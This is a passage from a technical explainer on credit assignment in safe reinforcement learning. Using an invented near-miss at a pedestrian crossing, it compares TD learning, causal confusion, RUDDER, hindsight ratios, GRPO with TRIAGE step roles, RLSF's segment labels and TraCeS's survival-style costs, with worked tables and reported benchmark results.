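Here α is the learning rate, say 0.1. Each update is less noisy because it includes the randomness of only one step, but the estimate for the next state may be wrong, and that error spreads to the estimates for earlier states.

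Information about a collision also takes many runs to reach the early states. Suppose a 200-step run always ends in a collision with a cost of 1, there is no discounting, and every estimate starts at zero. The first run changes only the last state's estimate, to 0.1, and the second raises the estimate for the state before it to 0.01. The first state's estimate doesn't change until the 200th run, and it takes about 2,000 runs to reach half its correct value. Until then, the early states look safer than they are.

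If α instead shrinks with every visit, so that each estimate is a plain average, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the delay. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) reports exponential growth for temporal-difference learning with delayed rewards. It also reports that a delayed reward can increase the noise in exponentially many Monte Carlo estimates.

Temporal-difference learning has another problem when the recorded state is incomplete. If the log contains only positions and speeds, a car is in the same state whether its driver is looking at a phone or watching the road. Both cases get the same *V*, so the glance at the phone seems to make no difference. A Monte Carlo estimate avoids this by linking the glance directly to the final result.

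A common compromise, TD(λ), passes each error back to earlier steps, giving smaller shares to those further back. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) object in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* that this makes time the only measure of relevance. At the pedestrian crossing, the braking came last, so it would receive more blame than the glance or the acceleration. Schubert adds that when a single wrong action spoils a run, all the correct actions before it get blamed too.

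### What recordings cannot show

Unlike a system that learns by acting, one that learns from recordings can't try a different action to see what changes, so the data can't always show which action caused a near-miss. If every driver who accelerates towards the crossing also glances at a phone, the recordings show that the two actions together reduce the margin by 28.75 m, but any split of that reduction between them fits the data equally well. More recordings of the same kind would not help. *CIVIL* (2025) gives an example from robotics, in which a person teaches a robot to pick up a cup that always stands beside a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl, which works in every training example.

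A learner can also mistake an effect of an action for its cause. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a network that learns to drive by behaviour cloning from images showing the dashboard and the view through the windscreen. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so the network doesn't brake for pedestrians. An identical network trained with the dashboard covered drives well.

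Testing on more recordings would not reveal the mistake, because the light and the braking also occur together in those. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier experiment that compared two networks in a realistic driving game. One received the car's recent path as input and the other did not. The first network predicted the recorded driving better, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance the other did and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. The results varied widely and the experiment was not designed to isolate the cause, but the pattern is what causal confusion would produce.

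De Haan and colleagues' remedy treats each of *n* observed features as either a cause of the expert's action or irrelevant, which gives 2^*n* combinations. They train one network to work with any combination, then find the right one by asking the expert what to do in selected states or by letting the network act and comparing total rewards. On two simple control tasks, letting the network act identified the true causes within tens of runs. On Atari games, asking the expert didn't help. The method needs features that are already cleanly separated, and they tested it only where they had added the misleading feature themselves. For a car, letting the network act means trying out versions that brake only when the light is on.

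Several later methods avoid these experiments or make them easier:

- *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with the common case in which a system learns to repeat its previous action, and it needs only the recordings.
- *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to find misleading features and hide them, without further questions to an expert. Its tests are on two small control tasks.
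- *GABRIL* (2025) records where the human demonstrator was looking and trains the network to attend to the same places.

Gaze would probably help with the dashboard light, but it may not help explain a near-miss, since the driver at the crossing was looking at the phone.

Causal confusion can affect reward learning as well as the copying of actions. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study in which robots learned a reward from people's comparisons of whole trajectories. The learned reward depended on the wrong features in all three tasks, even with large numbers of comparisons. A cost learned from safe and unsafe labels could also depend on the wrong features.

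### RUDDER: credit for changing the forecast

RUDDER tries to remove the delay. It trains a network with a memory to read a run step by step and forecast the final total at every step, then credits each step with the change in the forecast. With costs instead of rewards, the charge to step *t* is

$$b_t = q(s_t, a_t) - q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

where *q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected final cost after action *a* in state *s*. The first step is charged its whole forecast. Suppose a collision costs 10, a near-miss costs 1, an uneventful run costs nothing, and the forecasts at the crossing are as follows.

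| Step | Forecast cost | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Steady driving at 14 m/s | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Accelerates to 20 m/s | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Glances at phone | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Pedestrian steps out | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Brakes hard | 1.20 | −2.80 |
| Stops 1 m short | 1.00 | −0.20 |

The blame assigned to the actions adds up to 1, the penalty for the near-miss. The glance and the acceleration each receive a little blame before anything has gone wrong, and the braking receives a lot of credit. If each run were labeled only safe or unsafe, the braking would receive almost no credit, because a near-miss and a collision would both count as unsafe, and one of them was almost certain by the time the braking began.

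If a learner assigns blame to each step by the change in its forecast of a near-miss, the step when a pedestrian appears gets the most blame, even though the driver did nothing new. This happens because the change in the forecast includes the effects of everything that happened between the two steps, not just the driver's action. To isolate the driver's part, the learner has to compare the average blame for different actions in the same state, where the pedestrian has the same effect on each.

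Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that if the forecasts are perfect, the full expected penalty for an action appears immediately, so the learner only has to average the penalties assigned to that action. If the forecasts are wrong, RUDDER adds the remaining error as a correction, which keeps the run's total penalty unchanged. The best policy therefore stays the same, although learning is slower.

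In one test of RUDDER, an agent can run away from a bomb and collect small rewards immediately, or go to the bomb first for a 50% chance of a reward of 1,000 at the end. RUDDER learned to visit the bomb faster than every competing method, at every delay tested. Its advantage was smaller on 52 Atari games, where its final score was higher than that of the standard method it was built on in 29 games and lower in 23. Its largest gains were in games with long delays.

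The forecasts can miss an early cause if later states contain the same information. A network can identify a near-miss from a state in which the car is stopped 1 m from a pedestrian, without using the earlier acceleration. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this explaining away. They counter it by giving the network the differences between consecutive steps, so that it has to store what changed. The theory assumes these differences are independent, which is doubtful for a car that speeds up over 30 steps in a row.

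A more serious problem for assigning blame is that a forecast can be accurate without identifying the cause. Suppose the recording contains the car's speed but not the pedestrian. The first sign of danger in the recording is the hard braking, so the forecast cost jumps when the driver brakes. RUDDER then attributes the near-miss to the braking, even though the braking prevented a collision.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues suggest training the network on human demonstrations, and expect it to reward people's key actions even in runs that ended badly. This would work for near-misses only if the recordings included what the people were reacting to.

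*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes later methods that divide the total in simpler ways. One fits a score for each step so that the scores add up to the run's total, and another fits the total from a random sample of steps. The simplest gives every step an equal share, like the millionths of credit in Minsky's chess example, so only comparisons with other runs could distinguish the glance from the braking.

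### Hindsight: how likely was the action, given what followed?

Harutyunyan and colleagues start from the outcome and work backwards. Let π(*a*|*s*) be the probability of an action in a state, and *h*(*a*|*s*, *y*) its probability among runs that passed through the same state and later reached outcome *y*. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{h(a \mid s, y)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(y \mid s, a)}{P(y \mid s)}$$

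A ratio of 1 means the action did not change the chance of the outcome, and a ratio above 1 means it made the outcome more likely. An invented example has 10,000 runs past the crossing at 20 m/s.

| Driver | Runs | Near-misses | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glanced at phone | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| Watched the road | 9,500 | 80 | 0.84% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Drivers glanced in 5% of all runs (π) and in 20% of those that ended in a near-miss (*h*), a ratio of 4. When *y* is the run's total cost or reward, Harutyunyan and colleagues measure the action's contribution as 1 − π/*h*, which is 0.75 for the glance. At the overall rate of 1%, the 500 runs with a glance would have produced 5 near-misses. They produced 20, so 15 of the 20 near-misses, or three quarters, were above the number expected at that rate. The contribution of watching the road is about −0.19.

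Neither formula includes the length of the delay. A version that conditions on later states can also use one run to update the estimates for every action, including those not taken in that run. Schubert points out that this would be especially useful where trying an action is dangerous, provided the method has prior knowledge.

The ratio compares an action with what drivers usually do, so it can't detect a dangerous action that every driver takes. If every recorded driver speeds past the crossing, π and *h* are both 1 for speeding, so the ratio is 1 and speeding gets no blame.

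The calculation also requires the state to include everything that affected both the choice and the outcome. Engineers can record the observations an artificial agent uses to choose its actions, but human drivers react to things the recording may lack. If the state contains only speed, drivers might brake hard in 0.5% of moments overall but in 50% of the moments just before a near-miss. Braking would then have a ratio of 100 and a contribution of 0.99, higher than the glance's.

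The probabilities are also hard to estimate. With 1,000 runs instead of 10,000, the table would contain about two near-misses that followed a glance, and one more or fewer would change the ratio a lot. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning from limited data among the method's open questions, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) is another attempt to make the ratio usable in practice.

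Schubert found that a learner's estimate of *h* lagged because its policy kept changing. With the correct *h*, the learner clearly beat a standard method on all his tasks. A fixed set of recordings avoids the lag, since the demonstrators' policy doesn't change. But he also found that training *h* on data from a different policy could make it worse, so ratios from human driving may not suit a system that drives differently.

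### When success reinforces a near-miss

Both methods need an outcome that reflects the near-miss. Often the only outcome available is whether the task succeeded, and the driver at the crossing succeeded by reaching the other side. Training language-model agents currently involves the same problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, calls it the core bottleneck and says it gets harder as runs become more complex.

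A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task several times. It scores each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every action in an attempt receives the result as credit. If six of eight attempts succeed, every action in those six gets +0.58 and every action in the other two gets −1.73. An action that nearly ruined a successful attempt therefore gets the same credit as the action that rescued it.

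*TRIAGE* (2026) documents this in successful runs whose harmful steps received positive credit, and adds a correction for each step. A second language model, the judge, reads up to five steps before and after the one in question, without seeing the final result, and assigns the step one of four roles. The step's credit becomes

$$A_{\text{step}} = A_{\text{run}} + \lambda\, c_{\text{role}}$$

where *A*_run is the credit from GRPO, *c*_role is a constant for each role, and λ is 0.2 in two of the three test environments. In the example with six successes, this gives the following credit before a final rescaling.

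| Role | Constant | In a successful run | In a failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive progress | 1 | 0.78 | −1.53 |
| Useful exploration | 0.5 | 0.68 | −1.63 |
| Harmless, no progress | −0.1 | 0.56 | −1.75 |
| Regression | −0.5 | 0.48 | −1.83 |

The regression role covers steps that do damage or repeat earlier ones without providing new information. In a successful run, a regression step now receives less credit than a step in any other role, but in this example its credit is still positive. Rescaling subtracts the average of the whole batch, which may or may not make the credit negative. When all eight attempts succeed, the harmful step's credit is clearly negative because GRPO gives every step zero, leaving only the role constant.

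The correction still improved the success rates of a 7-billion-parameter model. The tests used the household and shopping tasks on which Wen and colleagues tested TrajEvolve, plus answering questions with a search engine.

| Training | Household | Search | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 79.6% | 43.3% | 70.1% |
| GRPO, twice as many training steps | 83.7% | not run | 73.4% |
| One progress score per step from the same judge | 84.8% | 45.9% | 72.1% |
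| TRIAGE without the regression penalty | 81.4% | 46.7% | 73.1% |
| TRIAGE | 87.5% | 48.1% | 77.2% |
| TRIAGE, judge answers without reasoning first | 76.8% | 45.0% | 65.4% |

Removing TRIAGE's penalty for regression lost most of its gain on household tasks and more than half on shopping. With a judge that answered without reasoning first, TRIAGE did worse than plain GRPO on both. The likely reason is that this judge was much worse at recognising harmful steps in runs that ended well, even though it hadn't seen the result. On 135 steps labelled by people, it scored 81 out of 100 for spotting regression in failed runs but 29 in successful ones, using F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Reasoning first raised the second score to 86.

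Much of what TRIAGE penalises is wasted effort. In the shopping task, regression mostly means clicking an option that is already selected, which is easier to recognise than danger. The judge's window of five steps either side would also be too short for driving. At ten steps per second, it covers half a second each way, so a judge looking at the driver's glance might see an empty road. *TRIAGE* states that assigning roles is not causal identification, and that proving a step was necessary would require counterfactual interventions in the environment.

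## One label for a whole stretch of behaviour: RLSF

Even when a reviewer has only marked whole runs as safe or unsafe, a learner can compare what happens in the two groups. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) turned this comparison into a method called Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), which is a baseline for later methods that use such labels.

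RLSF trains an agent in simulation and learns from labels on the agent's own runs. Chirra and colleagues preferred this to human demonstrations partly because people can't easily demonstrate a task for a robot with a different body. But the part of RLSF that assigns blame needs only runs and labels, so it would work the same way on labelled recordings of human drivers.

### How RLSF collects labels

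The designer supplies the reward and the limit on total cost. RLSF has to learn the cost function, which gives each step (an action in a particular state) a cost of either 0 or 1. It repeats four stages:

1. The agent makes a batch of runs with its current policy.
2. An evaluator, either a person or a program too expensive to consult all the time, watches some of the runs and labels each segment of *k* consecutive steps safe or unsafe.
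3. RLSF fits a cost function to the labels collected so far.
4. A standard algorithm called PPO-Lagrangian improves the policy. It penalises the inferred cost and raises the penalty while the total is over the limit.

The evaluator must label a segment unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. Chirra and colleagues considered letting evaluators count the unsafe states or use their own judgement, but expected people to label less consistently if they did. A segment can be as long as the whole run, in which case the run needs only one label.

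To reduce labelling, RLSF shows the evaluator only runs that contain enough states unlike any in the runs already labelled. In one test, selecting runs this way worked better with about 1,950 labelled runs than random or uncertainty-based selection did with 2,000.

### Why multiplying probabilities fails

Let *p*(*s*, *a*) be the learner's estimate of the probability that a step is safe. A segment is safe only if every step in it is, so the natural estimate for a segment from step *i* to step *j* is the product

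$$P = \prod_{t=i}^{j} p(s_t, a_t)$$

Training would then adjust the estimates to make the evaluator's labels as probable as possible, by minimizing a loss of −log *P* for each safe segment and −log(1 − *P*) for each unsafe one.

Long segments are a problem because *P* shrinks as they get longer. If the learner gives each step in a 500-step run a 99% probability of being safe, *P* is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. The learner then gives the run as a whole a more than 99% probability of being unsafe, even though it rates every step as almost certainly safe. An unsafe label nearly matches this estimate, so it changes very little, while a safe label changes each step's estimate about 150 times as strongly.

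The problem is worse early in training. A new network that gives every step a probability of 0.5 has a *P* of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. Ordinary single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, and unsafe labels then have no effect. If *P* is close to 1 and the label is unsafe, the correction is enormous. When Chirra and colleagues trained on this loss with whole-run labels, the corrections were large at first and soon either vanished or exploded.

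### Giving every step the label of its segment

RLSF avoids the product by changing what an unsafe label means. The correct probability of an unsafe label is 1 − ∏*p*, the chance that at least one step is unsafe. RLSF replaces it with ∏(1 − *p*), the chance that they all are. The logarithm then splits into a sum over steps:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{safe segments}}\;\sum_{t} \log p(s_t,a_t)\;-\sum_{\text{unsafe segments}}\;\sum_{t} \log\big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

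This is the loss for an ordinary classifier of single steps, where each step takes the label of its segment. Many of those labels are wrong, since an unsafe segment of 500 steps may contain 499 safe ones.

Chirra and colleagues prove that this surrogate loss is never smaller than the original, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the original. That bound can be very loose. For an unsafe 500-step run with every estimate at 0.99, the original loss is about 0.007 and the surrogate is about 2,300. Perfectly correct estimates would have an original loss of zero but an infinite surrogate loss, because they give safe steps in unsafe runs a probability of 1.

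The solution is more informative than the ceiling. If a step appears *g* times in safe segments and *b* times in unsafe ones, its part of the loss is −*g* log *p* − *b* log(1 − *p*), which is lowest at

$$p^{*} = \frac{g}{g+b}$$

A step's score is the share of its appearances that fall in safe segments. RLSF gives the step a cost of 1 if the score is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

Reddy, Varakantham and Paruchuri explain why this can work in their slides for *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*. An unsafe step always makes its segment unsafe, so it receives only unsafe labels, while a safe step receives both kinds. The slides assume that every safe step receives at least one safe label. A cutoff of a half requires more than that, because a safe step then needs at least as many safe labels as unsafe ones to be classified as safe.

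The problem has a longer history as multiple-instance learning, where a bag of items is labelled positive if any item in it is positive. Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, cite a 1998 proof by Blum and Kalai that when the items in a bag are independent, the task is as easy as learning from single items with errors in one direction only, but they call the independence assumption very limiting. They add that if every bag contains both a positive and a negative item, all the labels are positive and it is impossible to tell the items apart.

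### Why the errors lean towards caution

Suppose 1% of an agent's steps are unsafe and they occur at random. If each segment is 500 steps long, only about 0.7% of safe steps fall in a segment with no unsafe steps, so RLSF scores safe steps at about 0.007 and marks everything the agent does as unsafe. Safe steps would score at least 0.5 only if segments were 69 steps or shorter.

The truly unsafe steps in this example score exactly zero, so a lower cutoff would separate them from the safe ones. This assumes that safe steps occur independently of unsafe ones. If some safe steps tend to occur near unsafe ones, they score lower than other safe steps, and no cutoff is reliably right.

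Chirra and colleagues express the resulting error as a bias in the total cost of a policy. With *c** as the inferred cost and *c* as the true one,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t c^{*}_t\Big) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{\text{step } t \text{ is safe and } b > g\}\Big)$$

The right-hand side counts the safe steps that the policy takes and RLSF wrongly marks as unsafe. It can't be negative, because unsafe steps never appear in safe segments, so RLSF always marks them as unsafe. The inferred cost is therefore at least as high as the true cost, and a policy that keeps the inferred cost under the limit also keeps the true cost under it.

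This guarantee has several conditions:

- The evaluator applies the labelling rule without mistakes.
- Every step that the policy might take appears somewhere in the labelled runs.
- The classifier reaches the exact solution. A neural network only approximates it, and its estimate for one step affects its estimates for similar ones.
- Each step is safe or unsafe in itself, whatever comes before or after it.

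Chirra and colleagues expect the bias to shrink with more data or shorter segments, but it is guaranteed to disappear only when segments are one step long. More data of the same kind would reduce chance variation in the scores without changing their averages. The averages can change when the agent's behaviour does, since a safer agent produces more safe runs. But an agent that wrongly classifies a region as unsafe will avoid it and never collect the labels that would correct the mistake. Chirra and colleagues suggest this is one reason agents became too cautious when RLSF kept only its most recent labels.

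The RLSF paper also tests raising the cost limit by a fixed amount to offset the bias. On the task it used for this test, the agent earned more reward, and larger increases worked better. The guarantee holds only if the increase is no larger than the bias, which nobody knows in advance.

### How the method blames the brake

In this invented example, a reviewer labels 100 recorded drives past the pedestrian crossing, of which 10 are near-misses and 90 are safe. Each drive is one segment, and each action occurs at most once per drive.

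| Action | Near-misses | Safe drives | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | 9 | 3 | 3/12 = 0.25 | marked unsafe |
| Accelerating towards the crossing | 10 | 30 | 30/40 = 0.75 | marked safe |

All ten near-misses followed an acceleration, and none of the 60 drives without an acceleration ended in a near-miss. RLSF still marks accelerating, the cause of the near-misses, as safe because no pedestrian stepped out on most drives. It marks braking as unsafe, even though braking averted the collisions, because drivers rarely brake hard unless something is already wrong.

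Under the guarantee, labelling the acceleration safe isn't an error. The rule assumes that an unsafe step makes every run containing it unsafe, so a step that appears in 30 safe drives must be safe. A cause that leads to a near-miss only when a pedestrian is present doesn't fit the model. Blaming the brake does count as an error, which the theory classes as excess caution, but avoiding hard braking doesn't make a car cautious in any useful sense.

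An agent practising in simulation might recover from this. If it stopped braking, it would hit pedestrians, the evaluator would label those runs unsafe, and the agent would learn to penalise collisions too. A learner with only the 100 recordings has no collisions to learn from. The guarantee doesn't apply to this learner, because it requires labelled examples of every step the policy might take.

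Describing each step in more detail doesn't solve the problem either. It would separate braking for a pedestrian from braking at a red light, but the score for braking for a pedestrian could then fall to zero. The acceleration would still look the same in all 40 drives because the road ahead was empty each time.

Even single-step segments would not help to find the cause. If a state is unsafe when time-to-collision is under 1 second, an evaluator labelling every step of the original crossing run would mark most of the braking as unsafe and the whole acceleration as safe. In the 100 drives, the acceleration's score would rise from 0.75 to 1. One-step segments would remove the error in locating the unsafe moment, but the labels would still contain no information about what led to it.

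### The test tasks

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on eleven benchmark tasks and three driving scenarios. Most of the benchmarks come from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, *Safety-Gymnasium*, 2023). Its robots include Point and Car, which are fairly easy to control, and the four-legged Doggo, which is harder. Two other tasks, Blocked Swimmer and Biased Pendulum, come from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Like Safety-Gymnasium, they use the physics simulator MuJoCo.

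| Task | What earns reward | What has a cost | Steps per label | Runs labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (Point, Car) | moving around a circle | going beyond lines at *x* = ±0.7 | 500 | 890 and 1,063 |
| Blocked Swimmer | swimming to the right | passing *x* = 0.5 | 1,000 | 647 |
| Biased Pendulum | balancing a pole on a cart, with more reward further left | reaching *x* = −0.015 | 1,000 | 3,939 |
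| Half-Cheetah, Hopper, Walker2d | moving fast | exceeding half the top speed of an unconstrained agent | 1,000 | 1,925 to 4,170 |
| Goal (Point, Car) | reaching a target | hitting fixed or moving obstacles | 1 | 7,892 and 3,867 |
| Push (Point, Car) | pushing a block to a target | hitting obstacles | 1 | 6,409 and 3,368 |
| Driving (blocked road, lane change, overtaking) | getting up the road quickly | leaving the road, reversing, speeding, coming too close to another car | 1 | 2,912 to 6,242 |

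In several of the tasks, earning reward conflicts with staying safe. In the circle task, the robot is rewarded for following a circle that extends past the lines it has to stay within, so it must cut its path short. The driving cost is the closest to a near-miss, because a car incurs it for coming within a set distance of another car, even if they don't touch.

A script with access to the true cost, rather than a person, produced every label, so the tests meet the guarantee's condition that the evaluator never makes a mistake. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback would be noisier and suggest experiments with people.

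### What the experiments found

Chirra and colleagues mainly compared RLSF with two methods that imitate runs labelled good and avoid those labelled bad. One counts reward as part of what makes a run good, and the other keeps reward and safety separate. They also trained agents with PPO-Lagrangian on the true cost and reported only the best run, as a target for RLSF to match.

In one of the speed-limited tasks, where any violation was forbidden, the RLSF agent broke the limit in 0.05% of steps and earned a return (total reward) of 2,783. One imitation method broke it in 1.58% of steps and earned 2,196. The other never broke it but earned only 993. The best agent trained with the true cost broke it in 0.16% of steps and earned 2,947.

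The Goal and Push tasks allowed some cost. Each entry below gives return, then cost.

| Task | Cost limit | True cost known | Imitation methods | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 40 | 26.2, 34.2 | 1.6, 30.6 and 10.9, 52.8 | 24.7, 35.1 |
| Car Goal | 40 | 27.4, 41.7 | 1.1, 34.7 and 10.9, 33.3 | 24.3, 41.3 |
| Point Push | 35 | 6.0, 26.1 | 0.2, 22.9 and 3.6, 45.4 | 2.7, 30.5 |
| Car Push | 35 | 3.1, 20.5 | −3.0, 23.3 and 1.6, 36.6 | 1.5, 27.7 |

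In the table, RLSF has the best combination of reward and safety. Chirra and colleagues slightly overstate this result when they conclude that RLSF beat both imitation methods on both measures in every task. One imitation method had a lower cost than RLSF on all four tasks but achieved almost nothing, and the other matched or exceeded RLSF's return on the Push tasks but went over the cost limit. In the driving scenarios, RLSF's violation rate was similar to that of an agent trained on the true cost and far below that of one trained on reward alone.

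The Goal, Push and driving results do not test credit assignment, because RLSF received a label for every step. For Point Goal, that was about 7.9 million labels, more than any person could provide. The imitation methods received one label for every run. Chirra and colleagues describe having every run labelled as an advantage, but RLSF received a thousand labels for each run it queried.

Chirra and colleagues had practical reasons for using single steps. In Goal and Push, the robot touches an obstacle only briefly, and one contact would make a long segment unsafe. When they tried longer segments in Point Goal, the inferred costs were much too high and performance dropped significantly. In the driving scenarios, an untrained agent was so unsafe that every long segment would have received the same label. A near-miss is also usually a brief danger within a long recording, so a test of whole-run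 labels would have been most relevant in these tasks.

That leaves seven tasks as evidence for giving a whole run one label. In seven of the eleven benchmarks, RLSF came within about 80% of the best agent trained on the true cost. Both Goal tasks meet that standard on return and both Push tasks miss it, so whole-run labels were apparently good enough in five of the other seven tasks. In all seven of those tasks, the unsafe condition is being in a certain place or moving above a certain speed, and it can last for many steps.

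Other researchers reran RLSF with whole-run labels in *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025), and their results suggest that it is often too cautious. Its average cost was far below the limit of 25 on five of eight tasks but reached 33.8 on one, so the guarantee does not always hold in practice.

### Who traces the cause

The cost function in RLSF only identifies which steps are unsafe. Suppose the Car robot crosses the line in the Circle task because, a second earlier, it was going too fast to turn. An accurate cost function marks the steps beyond the line but not the earlier steps where the robot was going too fast. The agent learns to slow down in time because PPO-Lagrangian lets it try many approaches to the line and compare their total costs, which a learner with only recordings can't do.

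A learned cost function can also be useful to a different robot. Chirra and colleagues used the costs learned with the Point robot to train Doggo from scratch, with no new labels. In Circle, Doggo earned a return of 2.00 and broke the limit in 0.18% of steps, compared with 2.69 and 0.63% when trained on the true cost. In Goal, it earned 1.20 at a cost of 37.3, compared with 1.45 at a cost of 40.9. With the transferred costs, Doggo was somewhat safer and earned a lower return on both tasks, though each figure is an average of only three runs.

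To make the transfer possible, RLSF restricts the cost function's inputs to sensor readings about the surroundings, leaving out the robot's own speed and acceleration. This is reasonable when the danger is an obstacle or a boundary, but at the crossing the cost function would be unable to distinguish a car approaching at 20 m/s from one approaching at 14 m/s.

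## Scoring each step by how much it raises the chance of a violation: TraCeS

Low and colleagues presented TraCeS (Trajectory-based Constraint Estimation for Safety) at ICML in 2026. After each step in a run, it estimates the probability that no violation has happened so far. A step that lowers this probability a lot gets a high cost. RLSF instead gives every step in an unsafe run the same label and relies on safe runs to show which steps were harmless. RLSF also needs the designer to supply the limit on total cost, while TraCeS learns from labels alone.

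### A violation that cannot be undone

TraCeS assumes that once a run has broken the constraint, nothing later can repair it. The probability that no violation has occurred so far therefore can't rise as the run continues. Low and colleagues argue that the assumption is mild because, in most safety-critical settings, later actions can't undo an unsafe one. Their examples are crashing, entering a forbidden region and exceeding a total budget.

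A near-miss seems not to fit, since the danger passes. At the pedestrian crossing, the car is at rest two seconds after time-to-collision falls below the threshold, and nobody is at risk any more. But it remains true that the margin was once too small. In symbols, the run has violated the constraint by time *t* if

$$\min_{i\le t} m_i < \delta$$

and the minimum over a growing stretch of time can only fall. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) treats hard safety constraints in a similar way, by looking at whether a run becomes unsafe at least once.

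A reviewer labelling near-misses for TraCeS therefore has to say whether the margin has been too small at any point so far. If reviewers say whether the car is in danger now, their answers will switch back to "no" as the car stops, a change the model can't represent. The label also has to cover runs that end in harm, because otherwise a near-miss would stop being a violation when the car hit someone.

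Under this definition, once a run counts as a violation, its label can't get any worse. When time-to-collision at the crossing falls below 1 second, the car is still moving at 15 m/s and is 15 m from the pedestrian. If the driver then released the brake and hit the pedestrian, the label would be the same. Training on this label alone would not teach a system to keep braking after that point, so it would need a separate penalty for collisions.

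### From one probability to a cost for each step

Let *P*ₜ be the estimated probability that no violation has happened by the end of step *t*, with *P*₀ = 1. TraCeS writes the probability for a whole run as a product of ratios:

$$P_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{P_t}{P_{t-1}}$$

Multiplying the ratios together cancels everything except *P*_T. A ratio ρₜ of 1 means the step changed nothing, and a ratio near 0 means the run almost certainly became unsafe at that step. The cost of each step is −log ρₜ, so the costs add up to −log *P*_T.

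Suppose the estimator gives the crossing run these scores, which are invented.

| Step | Probability of no violation so far | Ratio | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerates to 20 m/s | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Glances at phone | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Pedestrian steps out | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| First second of braking | 0.30 | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| Rest of the braking | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The total is −ln 0.29, or about 1.24 before rounding. The braking receives 96% of it, and the acceleration and the glance together receive less than 3%. RUDDER's forecasts could give the braking credit for preventing a collision. TraCeS can't, because its probability never rises, so the lowest cost it can assign to any action is zero.

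Statisticians use the same factorisation in survival analysis, the study of the time until an event such as a death or a machine failure. The hazard in each period is the probability that the event happens then, given that it hasn't happened already. The probability of surviving several periods is the product of one minus each hazard (*An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes*, 2024). *Deep Recurrent Survival Analysis* (2018) used a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, to predict the hazards, and calculated the survival probability from them in this way.

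In TraCeS, 1 − ρₜ takes the place of the hazard. A hazard model usually predicts a future event, but the TraCeS estimator is given the state and action it scores, so its uncertainty is mostly about whether the labeller would count them as a violation.

### The estimator and its labels

The TraCeS estimator is also a recurrent network. After each step, it updates a summary of the earlier steps with the new state and action, then scores the step by comparing the old and new summaries. It needs this memory because the effect of a step can depend on what came before. If a task limits total cost to 25, an action with a cost of 1 is acceptable when the total so far is 3 but causes a violation when the total is already 25.

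Training adjusts the network to make the labels as probable as possible, using the loss that RLSF abandoned as unstable for long runs. To keep training stable, Low and colleagues add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, and cap the cost of any single step at 7. They also pretrain the estimator to about 95% accuracy on existing runs. Without pretraining, TraCeS still kept the average cost within the limit on the four tasks tested, though they describe its performance as weaker.

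It probably also helps that the labels cover parts of runs. At regular checkpoints, the labeller records whether a violation has happened yet. In the experiments with 1,000 labelled runs, checkpoints were 20 steps apart, so a 1,000-step run had 50 labels. Because a violation can't be undone, a reviewer could supply all 50 by marking the first checkpoint at which the run was unsafe. The labels therefore locate the start of the violation to within 20 steps before the estimator is applied.

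TraCeS also chooses which runs to label. Its estimator gives each step's score as a distribution, and TraCeS selects the runs whose total score is most uncertain relative to its size. With 1,000 labelled runs, random selection produced agents that exceeded the cost limit on two of twelve tasks, while selection by uncertainty kept the average cost within the limit on all twelve.

### Turning the probability into a cost limit

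The designer chooses *d*, the share of runs that should have no violation. Low and colleagues mostly use 0.9. The policy then has to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}(P_T) \ge d$$

Standard algorithms can't use this directly, because they need a limit on an average sum of costs and *P*_T is a product. Jensen's inequality provides the link. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

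$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi}(P_T) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}(\log P_T) \;=\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \rho_t\Big)$$

If the average total cost is at most −log *d*, the right-hand side is at least log *d*, so the original condition holds. For *d* = 0.9, the limit is about 0.105. TraCeS passes these costs and this limit to PPO-Lagrangian, which RLSF also uses.

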